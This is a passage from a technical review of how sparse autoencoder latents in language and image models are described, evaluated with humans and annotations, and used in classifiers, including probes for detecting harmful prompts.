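
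Their test of inputs was lenient. A language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. A description could therefore pass when only one of the first five sentences activated the latent, as long as none of the other five did.

It may be possible to describe some latents only by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that made the model write words about reputation, but the inputs that activated it had no simple description. Its detection score was 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Across latents, fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation, so a low score on input-based tests does not mean a latent has no role that can be described.

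### Whether a latent responds to new examples

A description can be correct about every text that activates a latent even if the latent doesn't activate on many similar texts. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a latent and had it write ten similar ones. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of the new passages that activated it. Adding written descriptions of the latent to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate it, apparently because many descriptions were too general, so they left the descriptions out.

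In an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested latents had an automated interpretation score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. A high interpretation score therefore doesn't guarantee that a latent responds reliably to its concept.

To rule out bad test passages, human raters compared 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a latent with real examples for that latent. Without knowing which texts were which, they rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of other texts that did activate the latent.

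Average sensitivity was high but fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. These averages probably overstate the sensitivity of the larger SAEs, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that often stopped responding when the example passages were shortened. This removed 79% of the latents in the largest SAEs. The new texts also mostly imitated passages that strongly activated the latent, so a latent for harmful requests, for instance, could score well and still miss requests unlike those that activate it most.

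### Double meanings and repeated meanings

Yes/no tests can also miss a latent's second meaning. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but on only 0.01% of tokens. A random set of test passages will probably mention neither. The description "Socrates" then gets a perfect score because the judge correctly predicts that the latent is inactive in every passage.

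Their own test avoids this by choosing one passage each from the latent's low, medium and high activations. A judge must order the three passages using only the description, and guessing would succeed one time in six. In a check on 80 synthetic latents, they compared the correct description with one that swapped the medium and high cases. Their test gave the correct description a higher score for all 80 latents, while yes/no scoring did so for at most 22.

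Zhang and Wang applied the test to more than 600 SAEs and grouped latents by dominance, a latent's average share of an input's total latent activation. If three latents are active at 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. The judge ordered all three passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. It did worse on the most dominant quarter in 65% of SAEs.

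They conclude that SAEs have hidden polysemanticity where it matters most. The pattern is consistent, but the difference is only 2.3 percentage points. A judge could also fail because a description gives the right concept but doesn't explain what makes the latent activate more or less strongly. Dominance measures a latent's share of the SAE's activation, which may differ from its effect on the model's output.

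The dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

Redundant latents can have different descriptions. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". In a sample, the first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only 7 in common. Yet their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the activations on the same test prompts made the word "aim" more likely by a similar amount. Zhang and Wang call this sharding. Someone who read only the descriptions "definite articles" and "possessives" would have no reason to expect similar effects.

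### Studies with people

Few studies have tested whether people can predict what latents do, and those that exist are small. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used no descriptions, arguing that a person can understand a latent intuitively without being able to put its meaning into words. In their test, a person sees five passages, four of which activate a latent, and has to pick the one that doesn't. People were right 65% of the time across 56 latents from a small language model, compared with 20% by chance, and 78% of the time on the strongest activations. For one latent in seven, accuracy was below 30%. The raters were Paulo and Belrose, who presumably had more practice than most people.

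Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, asked survey participants to describe two latents of an image model from example pictures and then predict how active the latents would be in parts of new pictures. Most people correctly named the concepts, "branches" and "water", but found the predictions harder. Their predictions correlated with the true values at 0.51 and 0.63 on average, while a language model working from captions reached 0.66 and 0.88. Only 7 of 16 people recognised all or nearly all of the pictures in which the latent was completely inactive. People may therefore name a latent correctly without knowing exactly when it is active, although two latents are far too few to generalise from.

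Another study, *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), gave people a tutorial and then 30 minutes to explore a news classifier through its SAE latents. They could see each latent's activation values and top example and compare them with the classifier's predictions and errors. This is closer to how people would use latents in practice. But none of these three studies asked outsiders to use only a written description to predict both a latent's activity and the effect of changing it.

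Automatic measures of whether a latent has a single meaning are no substitute, because they disagree with one another. Chiaburu and colleagues found no strong correlation between their automated interpretation score and standard measures of SAE quality. One of those measures checks whether the images that activate a latent have similar embeddings in another model. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) shows that the result depends on the choice of that model. The average cosine similarity between images is 0.52 in CLIP but 0.07 in DINOv3, so latents seem more coherent when researchers use CLIP. Filus and Pokuciński instead compare the sets of latents that are active on different images, which avoids the need for another model but uses the SAE's own latents to evaluate it.

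### Comparison with human annotations

Images that people have already labelled allow a larger test. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as breast pattern, and everyday scenes with labelled objects. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on embeddings from two image models. For each label, they looked for the single latent whose activity matched it best, and then for the best-matching group of up to three latents. A group counted as active if any of its latents was active.

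Groups of latents consistently matched the labels better than single latents did. This agrees with the HowNet comparison, where most concepts required dozens of latents. *AlignSAE* (2025) reports an even wider spread in a language model, where an ordinary SAE split each of six relations among hundreds or thousands of latents.

A match could still arise because a latent responds to something that usually accompanies the attribute. A latent that matches "spotted breast" might really detect a species with a spotted breast. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute, such as the same bird with a solid or a spotted breast. They then computed

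score = (change in activity for the added attribute) − (change in activity for the removed attribute),

where each change is the share of pairs in which the matching group switches on, minus the share in which it switches off. If the "spotted" group switches on in 40% of pairs and the "solid" group switches off in 30%, with no changes the other way, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. For the scenes, they only removed objects, so the first term was zero.

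An untrained SAE scored close to zero on this test, while some popular measures barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. SAEs that matched the labels better did not always respond better to the edits. For TopK SAEs on the bird pictures, the matches improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On the scenes, match quality and response to edits were almost uncorrelated across SAEs when groups of latents were matched to labels, and negatively correlated when single latents were matched.

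This is good evidence that a label can fit a latent's activity without naming what the latent responds to, but weaker evidence about how many latents people could describe. A latent for something the annotators never labelled, such as a blurred background, would not count here even if anyone could easily describe it.

### Active latents as a list of concepts

Even if each latent had a good description, the descriptions of the active latents together might not describe the input. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with small changes in meaning. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if the active latents were a list of concepts, adding "yellow" should add latents without removing those for "shovel".

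They compared the latents active on the noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" with those active on the same noun after up to five adjectives. They used 200 such series and models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Typically, 20–60% of the original latents became inactive, with larger losses as the number of adjectives increased. In artificial data built from known directions, wide enough SAEs mostly kept the original latents, so using an SAE does not by itself cause this loss. TopK SAEs are an exception, since they can activate a new latent only by switching off another.

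Absorption could explain some of the loss, but Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed to reduce absorption, showed a similar pattern. In middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at earlier layers for the longer phrase, so the model may have already used the information or may no longer need it at that position.

Some lost latents are consistent with the idea of a list. A latent for nouns that come directly after "a" should switch off when "yellow" comes in between, but the lost-latent rate still counts this as a loss. The result therefore doesn't show that the model loses 20–60% of what it represents about shovels. But it does mean that people can't use the number of differences between two lists of active latents to measure how much the meaning has changed.

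Bolik and colleagues also compared words by the share of active latents they had in common. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but in most categories, the overlap between an item's latents and those for the category word had almost no correlation with how typical people judged the item to be. Comparing the language model's activations directly also predicts these judgments poorly, so the mismatch may come from the model as much as from the SAE.

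### Meaning as use inside the network

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that every variable in a network has a meaning people can state in isolation. Even if networks represent all their variables as directions in superposition, many of those directions could have no simple description. Smith's example is the counter in a computer program that repeats a step a fixed number of times. The counter has a clear function, but its value of 7 corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so people can understand it only by knowing what the program does with it. Smith argues more generally, adapting a remark of Wittgenstein's, that a feature's meaning is its use in the network.

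If this is right, a label based on a latent's strongest examples can be wrong even when those examples have an obvious theme. In small Pythia models, Smith looked at latents that seemed to carry a noun's number across a relative clause. Many of them appeared to have a narrower role in their strongest examples from general text. A label based on those examples would leave out what the latents did in the relative clauses.

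Smith also questions whether there are single concepts for latents to match. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of breeds, and it is unclear whether "greyhound" is simpler or more complex than "dog". Whether a latent has one meaning or several therefore depends partly on which words we start from. Filus and Pokuciński note that researchers still have no agreed way to define or measure whether a latent has a single meaning.

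It is unknown how common variables like the loop counter are in language models, and Smith presents them as plausible, not as something researchers have found. People could describe the running character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku once they understood the task, but that count is also a property of the text, so it is easier to name than a purely internal counter. People could also coin new words for what they find. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats a concept as a set of inputs, and calls it a "machine-only concept" if a latent picks out the set but human vocabulary has no name for it. A new word would help only if people could learn from examples when to apply it, and the test with five passages measures whether they can.

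Smith accepts that a partial description can still be useful. It helps more with finding examples of something than with guaranteeing that none were missed. For example, a latent for harmful requests that responds to only half of them can lead an investigator to real cases, but if it is inactive on a particular request, that is only weak evidence that the request is harmless.

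## How well classifiers built on the features perform

A latent that responds to only half of the relevant texts could still be useful in a classifier, which can combine it with other latents. Classifiers also let researchers test SAEs without knowing the network's true features. If latents correspond to concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them should need fewer labelled examples than one trained on the raw activation, and should be less likely to rely on coincidences in those examples. Most comparisons since 2024 have not found this advantage.

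### Building and scoring a sparse probe

Suppose we have a set of sentences and know which of them mention a living room. A dense probe is usually a logistic regression on the whole activation x. It turns a weighted sum of the entries into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · x − b)),

and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is high for the positive examples and low for the negative ones. A sparse probe uses the values of a few latents in place of x:

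1. Run every sentence through the model and the SAE, and record the latents' values, often at the last token.
2. Average each latent's values over the positive examples and over the negative ones, and keep the k latents whose two averages differ most.
3. Fit a logistic regression to those k values.

As Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) note in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, the second step favours latents with large values. For example, a latent that averages 20 on positive examples and 18 on negative ones has a difference of 2. It ranks above a latent that is always 1 on positive examples and 0 on negative ones, even though the second separates the classes perfectly. Choi and colleagues avoid this by first dividing each latent's values by its average value when active.

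The usual score is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two positive examples score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negative ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the positive example scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on the cut-off between yes and no or on how common positive examples are. Like the detection scores for descriptions, it can therefore be high even if most of the probe's positive predictions on ordinary text would be false.

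### A comparison on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two kinds of probe on 113 yes/no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on the front page, whether a name belonged to a basketball player and whether one sentence logically followed from another. They used activations from Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text and public Gemma Scope SAEs. Their sparse probes used 16 or 128 latents. They compared these with five kinds of classifier trained directly on the activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

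The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to the five ordinary methods would improve results. For each task, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data kept out of training and measured its AUC on separate test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes included. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was picked for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Adding an option can lower test AUC because a probe may do best on the validation data by luck. But the best SAE probe also did worse than the best ordinary method when the researchers compared the two directly, so the selection procedure does not explain the result.

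This result did not surprise them, since SAEs can add little to a dense probe when data are plentiful. They expected SAEs to be more useful in harder conditions.

| Condition | What the team changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
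| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Shifted inputs | New language, altered names or harder examples, on 8 tasks | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

The tests for the last two conditions compared one SAE probe with logistic regression, because the validation data no longer resembled the test data and could not be used to choose a method.

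The living-room task shows how a latent can fail on shifted inputs. One latent, described as responding to mentions of living rooms or parlours, had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences, but this fell to 0.64 when the team translated the test sentences into French. The latent was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. A language model ranked it first among the probe's eight latents for the relevance of its description, but keeping only this latent raised the probe's AUC on French by just 0.024. The latent ranked last, supposedly for laboratory equipment, did slightly better on French than the living-room latent.

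The results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B with TopK SAEs. In a separate test of eight SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B, newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant. Probes worked better with SAEs that had a higher L0, and AUC rose with the number of latents on almost every task. Dictionary size hardly mattered. The team used the layer where the dense probes worked best, which may have helped those probes a little. But it also used test results to choose the SAEs and the number of latents, which would have helped the SAE probes.

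The two lead researchers had been more favourable to SAEs in an earlier post. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe the new results as "substantially more negative".

### Detecting a concept from its description

A sparse probe needs labelled examples to choose its latents. If the latents already have good descriptions, we should be able to pick one by its description and use it directly. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts for each of four layers. Each concept was the automatically written description of a latent in a public SAE, and the SAE's detector was that latent. The trained methods learned from 144 examples per concept, half of them texts in which GPT-4o-mini had included the concept. The test also contained difficult negative examples that used a related word in a different sense.

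| Method | Uses the labelled examples | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two classes' average activations | Yes | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | No | 0.929 |
| Best single latent, chosen with the labels | Yes | 0.917 |
| Word counts | Yes | 0.914 |
| The latent with the matching description | No | 0.695 |

Most of the gap between the described latent and the linear probe disappeared once the team could choose any latent in the same SAE. The SAEs therefore usually had a latent that could detect the concept, but the descriptions identified the wrong one. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor result at least partly to the descriptions, which often concern single tokens and miss broader themes. However, the score of 0.917 is only slightly better than that from counting words, so results on these artificial texts do not show that even the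 best latents detect more than vocabulary.

The team made the test more like ordinary text by adding negative examples until only about 1% of examples were positive. At one layer of the smaller model, this lowered the described latent's F1 from 0.77 to 0.28 and the linear probe's F1 from 0.91 to 0.68.

### Harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect whether a user's prompt to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had a harmful purpose, a task with a direct use in AI safety. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's refusal to help. Some of the harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The team trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, which included new jailbreaks and harmless prompts that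 looked harmful in new ways. They hoped that a probe with only a few latents would ignore incidental patterns in the training data and so perform better on the new prompts.

The dense probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. No single latent could fit the training data. About 20 latents together could, and they did well on similar prompts but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the dense probe. A dense probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction did significantly worse on the new prompts than one trained on the original activation, so some of the relevant information must have been in the SAE's error.

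The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs. The team had used their latents to find accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as a closing bracket at the end, and removed these before training any of the probes. Otherwise, the dense probe might have relied on those differences. The team still considered the result, together with similar findings elsewhere, a good reason to give SAE research a lower priority.

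One possible explanation is that the model has no single feature for harmful intent. Another is that the SAE learned the feature badly. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) rules out the first kind of explanation by using artificial activations with known features. Logistic regressions on these activations detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE design. SAEs can therefore perform worse than dense probes even when every target is a real feature. But the sample contained 2 million activations, so the result doesn't show which method would do better with ten examples. The dense probes' average AUC was 0.9999, so a classifier can have an almost perfect AUC and still make errors that lower its F1.

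### When SAE probes did better

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) found that SAE probes had a small advantage over dense probes on artificial texts about biological weapons. Both probes used every token instead of only the last one. The researchers used max-pooling, which takes the highest value anywhere in the text, on each latent for the SAE probe and on each entry of the activation for the dense probe. Kantamneni and colleagues object that this makes the dense probe too weak. A latent's highest value shows how strongly its concept appeared, if it has one, but a single entry of an activation usually has no clear meaning, so its highest value shows very little.

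They suggest an alternative that learns which tokens to use. For the activation x_t at token t, it computes

score = Σ a_t (v · x_t), with a_t = exp(q · x_t) / Σ exp(q · x_s),

where training sets both q, which determines how much weight each token gets, and v, which looks for the concept. Max-pooled SAE probes beat an ordinary last-token probe on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2% for last-token SAE probes. When the researchers could also choose the new kind of dense probe, the SAE probes won on only 8.7%. They describe this as a test on 60 tasks, but none of the percentages corresponds to a whole number of wins out of 60. They would fit 9, 1 and 4 wins out of 46, so the differences may come from just a few tasks.

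Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported more positive results in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They used Gemma 2 models to detect jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic comments in several languages. They summed each latent's values over all tokens, set totals above 1 to 1 and the rest to 0, and fitted a logistic regression to all the latents. On toxic comments, this gave an F1 of 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.80–0.85 for a dense probe and 0.75–0.80 for a sparse probe. Training on English and testing on another language lowered the F1 by 15–20%. Across all such transfers, using all the latents gave the highest peak scores, but sparse probes with 10 to 50 latents did better on average.

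Again, the SAE classifier used the whole text while the dense probe used only the last token, so the gain could come from the extra tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues converted their own max-pooled values into ones and zeros, the SAE probes got worse.

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers Tillman and Mossing (2025) also found an advantage for SAEs. They trained an SAE with about 500,000 latents on a version of GPT-4o, then trained probes to detect violence, harassment, wrong answers and positive film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes, which worked best with about 1,000 latents, beat probes on raw activations that were either max-pooled or taken from the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues had found that max-pooling raw activations works poorly. Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes only when computing power is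 limited at the time of use. Otherwise, they prefer to ask the model about the category, for example whether a passage contains violence, and then train a dense probe on the resulting activations.

The number of tokens used is not enough to explain all the disagreement. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that the studies also chose different latents, classifiers and dense probes, so their results need not contradict one another. None of the positive studies described here shows that SAE probes beat a dense probe that can learn which tokens to use.

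### Classifying by the name of a class

Saurez and colleagues instead used classification as evidence that SAEs recover the context-invariant directions their theorem predicts. They trained an SAE on the output of each attention head, using only prompts that hint at a class without naming it, such as "The fruit associated with Newton's discovery of gravity". To classify a prompt, they encoded it and each class name, such as "Apple", with the SAE, and scaled each name's vector of latent values to unit length. They then chose the class whose vector had the largest dot product with the prompt's. The "class names only" column in the table gives results for the same method without an SAE, using the names' activations minus their average.

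| Task | Guessing (%) | Class names only, LLaMA3-8B (%) | SAE, LLaMA3-8B (%) | SAE, GPT-2 Small (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 17 | 84 | 92 | 27 |
| Countries | 20 | 83 | 76 | 40 |
| Cartoon characters | 17 | 54 | 54 | 20 |
| Authors | 17 | 63 | 70 | 16 |
| Languages | 17 | 89 | 94 | 84 |
| Emotions | 17 | 52 | 38 | 18 |
| Fruits | 25 | 59 | 64 | 31 |
| Companies | 25 | 80 | 77 | 53 |

The SAEs were trained without the class names, so the good results do not just reflect memorised links between names and prompts. In LLaMA3-8B, the class names' latents clearly carried information about most of the classes. But the SAE outperformed the plain activations on only four of the eight tasks, and was much worse on emotions. In GPT-2 Small, performance on several tasks was close to chance. Its high score for languages is less impressive than it looks, because Russian, Hindi and Mandarin are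 easy to tell apart by script alone.

Each figure is also the accuracy of the best attention head, apparently chosen on the same prompts. If every head's predictions were random and independent, with six classes and 300 prompts, we would expect the best of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads to be right about 22% of the time and the best of LLaMA3-8B's 1,024 heads about 24%. GPT-2 Small's results for cartoon characters, authors and emotions are all below 22%. Choosing the best of many random heads cannot explain LLaMA3-8B's 92% on animals or even its 38% on emotions.

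The datasets were small, with about 200 to 360 prompts per task, and the paper describes them inconsistently. Its main table lists six authors with 50 quotations each, but its appendix lists seven with 20 each. With seven authors, random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. More importantly, the team trained the SAEs on the same prompts it used to test them. An SAE trained only on descriptions of animals has to use its latents for whatever distinguishes those descriptions, so its success does not show that an SAE trained on general text would have latents for the same classes.

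The classifier also compares whole lists of latents, so a good score does not require any single latent to represent "mammal" or "France". Filus and Pokuciński trained linear classifiers on all the latents of various image SAEs, and most distinguished 100 kinds of object with more than 85% accuracy. Even an SAE with random weights might preserve enough of the similarity between activations for the classifier to label some prompts correctly. Saurez and colleagues do not report testing one.

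They come closer to testing individual latents by comparing, for each animal class, the 32 latents most active on the class name with the 32 active most often across its prompts. The two sets shared 15 latents for mammals, 22 for birds, 23 for fish and 25 for reptiles. They call this overlap "astonishing", but they don't report the number of latents in the SAE or the overlap between one class's name and another class's prompts. If the SAE had 4,096 latents, two random sets of 32 would share only 0.25 on average, but real latents differ greatly in how often they are active. If 20 latents responded to every animal, the name "fish" would share at least 20 with the prompts about birds. The overlaps would be evidence of class-specific latents only if they were much larger within a class than between classes.

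### Known and unknown concepts

The negative results may reflect the choice of task as well as the quality of SAEs. In their position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept that SAEs are poor at detecting a concept that someone has already specified, but argue that they are more useful for finding unknown concepts. A dense probe can learn to recognise headlines about protests, but someone must first think of protests as a concept to look for. An SAE provides a long list of candidate concepts, which researchers can search for those that predict whatever they are interested in.

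One study used SAEs to look for reasons why some news headlines attract more readers. The researchers trained an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, selected latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older methods such as topic models, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. Researchers at Anthropic used a close relative of the SAE to study how a model writes rhyming couplets. After the first line, which ended in "grab it", they found an active latent for "rabbit", the word that would end the next line. Experiments that changed the activations confirmed that the model was planning ahead.

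Missed cases matter less in this kind of work than in detection. If a latent for protests fails to activate on half of the headlines about protests, researchers can still use it to form the hypothesis that protests attract readers, then test that hypothesis on all the headlines without the SAE.

Peng and colleagues suggest that SAEs do worse at detection because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. Google DeepMind's test with reconstructions supports this, but lost information cannot be the whole explanation. With only a few training examples, a classifier could still do better on a representation that has lost information if the concept were easier to find in it. The scarce-data tests were a direct check for this advantage, and on average SAEs did not show it.

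The distinction between known and unknown concepts also fits the published results less neatly than the position paper claims. Gallifant and colleagues and Tillman and Mossing reported gains on known concepts, though weak dense-probe baselines may explain them. The main study showing that the features help discover unknown concepts was by the same five researchers as the position paper, so independent evidence for that claim was still limited.

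Claims about discovery also need to be tested against strong baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished ChatGPT's text from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to punctuation. This led them to notice that the dataset was flawed, because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop. But an ordinary logistic regression would have revealed the same flaw, because it was also most active on punctuation when they ran it over a large collection of other text.

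In a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, another latent led Kantamneni and colleagues to notice wrong labels, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco" marked as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. The latent was more accurate than logistic regression on those disputed sentences, but the two were about equally accurate overall when judged by the language models' vote, so the latent must have done worse on the other 75%. Logistic regression also found many of the mislabelled sentences. The researchers still see some advantages in SAEs for this work, because public latents already have descriptions and a sparse probe can reveal several separate clues, while a dense probe gives only one combined direction.

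## What a good classification score does and does not show

Researchers also treat classification scores as evidence about the latents themselves. Suppose a probe on SAE latents separates headlines about protests from other headlines with 95% accuracy. The table lists conclusions someone might draw, ordered from weakest to strongest, and the evidence each one needs.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
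|---|---|
| The activations contain the information | Some classifier beats guessing on new headlines |
| The information is linearly readable | A linear probe does so without just memorising words |
| A few latents hold it | A probe on those latents does about as well as a dense probe, and clearly better than one on random directions |
| One latent tracks protests and nothing else | In ordinary text, the latent is active on nearly all mentions of protests and on little else, and it switches off when an edit removes only the protest |
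| The model uses that latent | Giving the latent a realistic new value changes the output as predicted |
| The latent is a unit | The latent recurs in other training runs and does not split into parts that the model uses separately |

The weakest claim, that the activations contain the information, is almost always true because the headline itself contains it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if an activation preserves all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. The score is direct evidence about a few latents only if the probe used just those latents.

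### Classifiers that use every latent

A classifier that uses the whole list of latent values z can't give credit to any single latent. A linear classifier computes w · z + b. If we rotate every z with a matrix R and rotate the weights in the same way, then

(Rw) · (Rz) = w · z,

so every prediction stays the same. Training on the rotated values would also find weights that work equally well, because the usual penalty in logistic regression depends only on the length of w, and rotation leaves lengths unchanged.

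Saurez and colleagues' method, which compares a prompt's latent values with those of each class name, has the same property. Suppose one latent is 1 only for mammals and another is 1 only for birds, so the two classes have the values (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first number is now a contrast between mammals and birds, and the second is the same for both, so neither stands for "mammal" or "bird". But the dot product is still 1 within a class and 0 between classes, so the classifier is exactly as accurate as before.

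The rotated lists contain negative numbers and are no longer sparse, so no SAE would produce them. But being non-negative and sparse is what makes latents candidates for units, and this kind of score doesn't depend on either property. The score of a probe that may use only a few latents does depend on them, which makes it a better test.

### Rare concepts and false alarms

Rare concepts cause the same problem for single latents as for written descriptions. Suppose a latent is active on 90% of headlines about protests and on 1% of other headlines. If half of the test headlines are about protests, its accuracy is (90 + 99) / 2 = 94.5%.

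Now suppose only one headline in 1,000 is about a protest. Among 100,000 headlines, 100 are about protests, and the latent is active on 90 of them. It is also active on 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 headlines. Only 90 of the 1,089 headlines on which it is active, or about 8%, are about protests.

For half of the activations to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09%. This would raise accuracy on balanced data only from 94.5% to 95.0%, so a balanced test barely distinguishes a latent that is usually wrong when it activates from one that is right half the time. The difference would be obvious in a sample of ordinary texts on which the latent is active.

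Probes can hide false alarms in another way. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) notes that a sparse probe learns its own threshold, so it can ignore a latent's weak activations on unrelated inputs. Someone who takes any activation of the latent to mean "protest" would be misled by those weak activations.

A latent may also track something other than the concept in the label. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.78, although its description was about strings of numbers. Another identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.99, but its description was about the names of researchers. They concluded that the first latent was probably relying on a coincidence in the data and that the second latent's description was wrong, a distinction they could not have drawn from the AUCs alone.

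### What probes miss about write directions

A probe uses only a latent's activation value, which comes from the encoder, so its accuracy doesn't depend on the write direction, the vector that people add when they steer a model. Chanin showed this by shuffling the write directions among the latents of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Probes with five latents had an accuracy of 0.858 before the shuffle and 0.857 after. The description score stayed at 0.790 because it doesn't depend on the write directions either. But the score on an editing test fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

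Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features. With 16 latents, probes for single features that the SAEs had room to learn were more than 99% accurate for almost every SAE. But the average cosine similarity between the latents and their matching true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so probes can be almost perfectly accurate even when the latents' directions are quite far from those of the true features.

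Probing scores were still useful for comparing these SAEs. With one latent per probe, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how well the directions matched. A higher score can therefore be evidence that one SAE is better than another, even if it doesn't show that either has found the true features.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also score well because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang studied this with ELMo, an early language model, and probes that predicted each word's part of speech. For comparison, they made a control task by giving every distinct word a random tag. "Dog" might always count as an adverb, for example, whatever the sentence. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined

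selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The neural-network probe was no better than the linear probe at the real task but much better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Accuracy on the untrained network came within 0.3 points of accuracy on ELMo's second layer, so by that measure alone, training the layer seems to have added almost nothing. But words were harder to memorise from the trained layer, so the probe on that layer probably relied less on word identity.

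*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, interprets low selectivity as a sign that we can't tell what the probe relied on, which does not prove that the probe's result is worthless. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language, because it gives each word one random tag, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best model for such a task memorises the tag for each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74% on a control task and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Activations identify the word, so success on a control task depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels with the probe's help,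 and a probe that memorises needs more bits.

Control labels are most useful when they preserve the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Success depended on the state's position in the reasoning, so a probe could have learned only the position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. The probes trained on real labels beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

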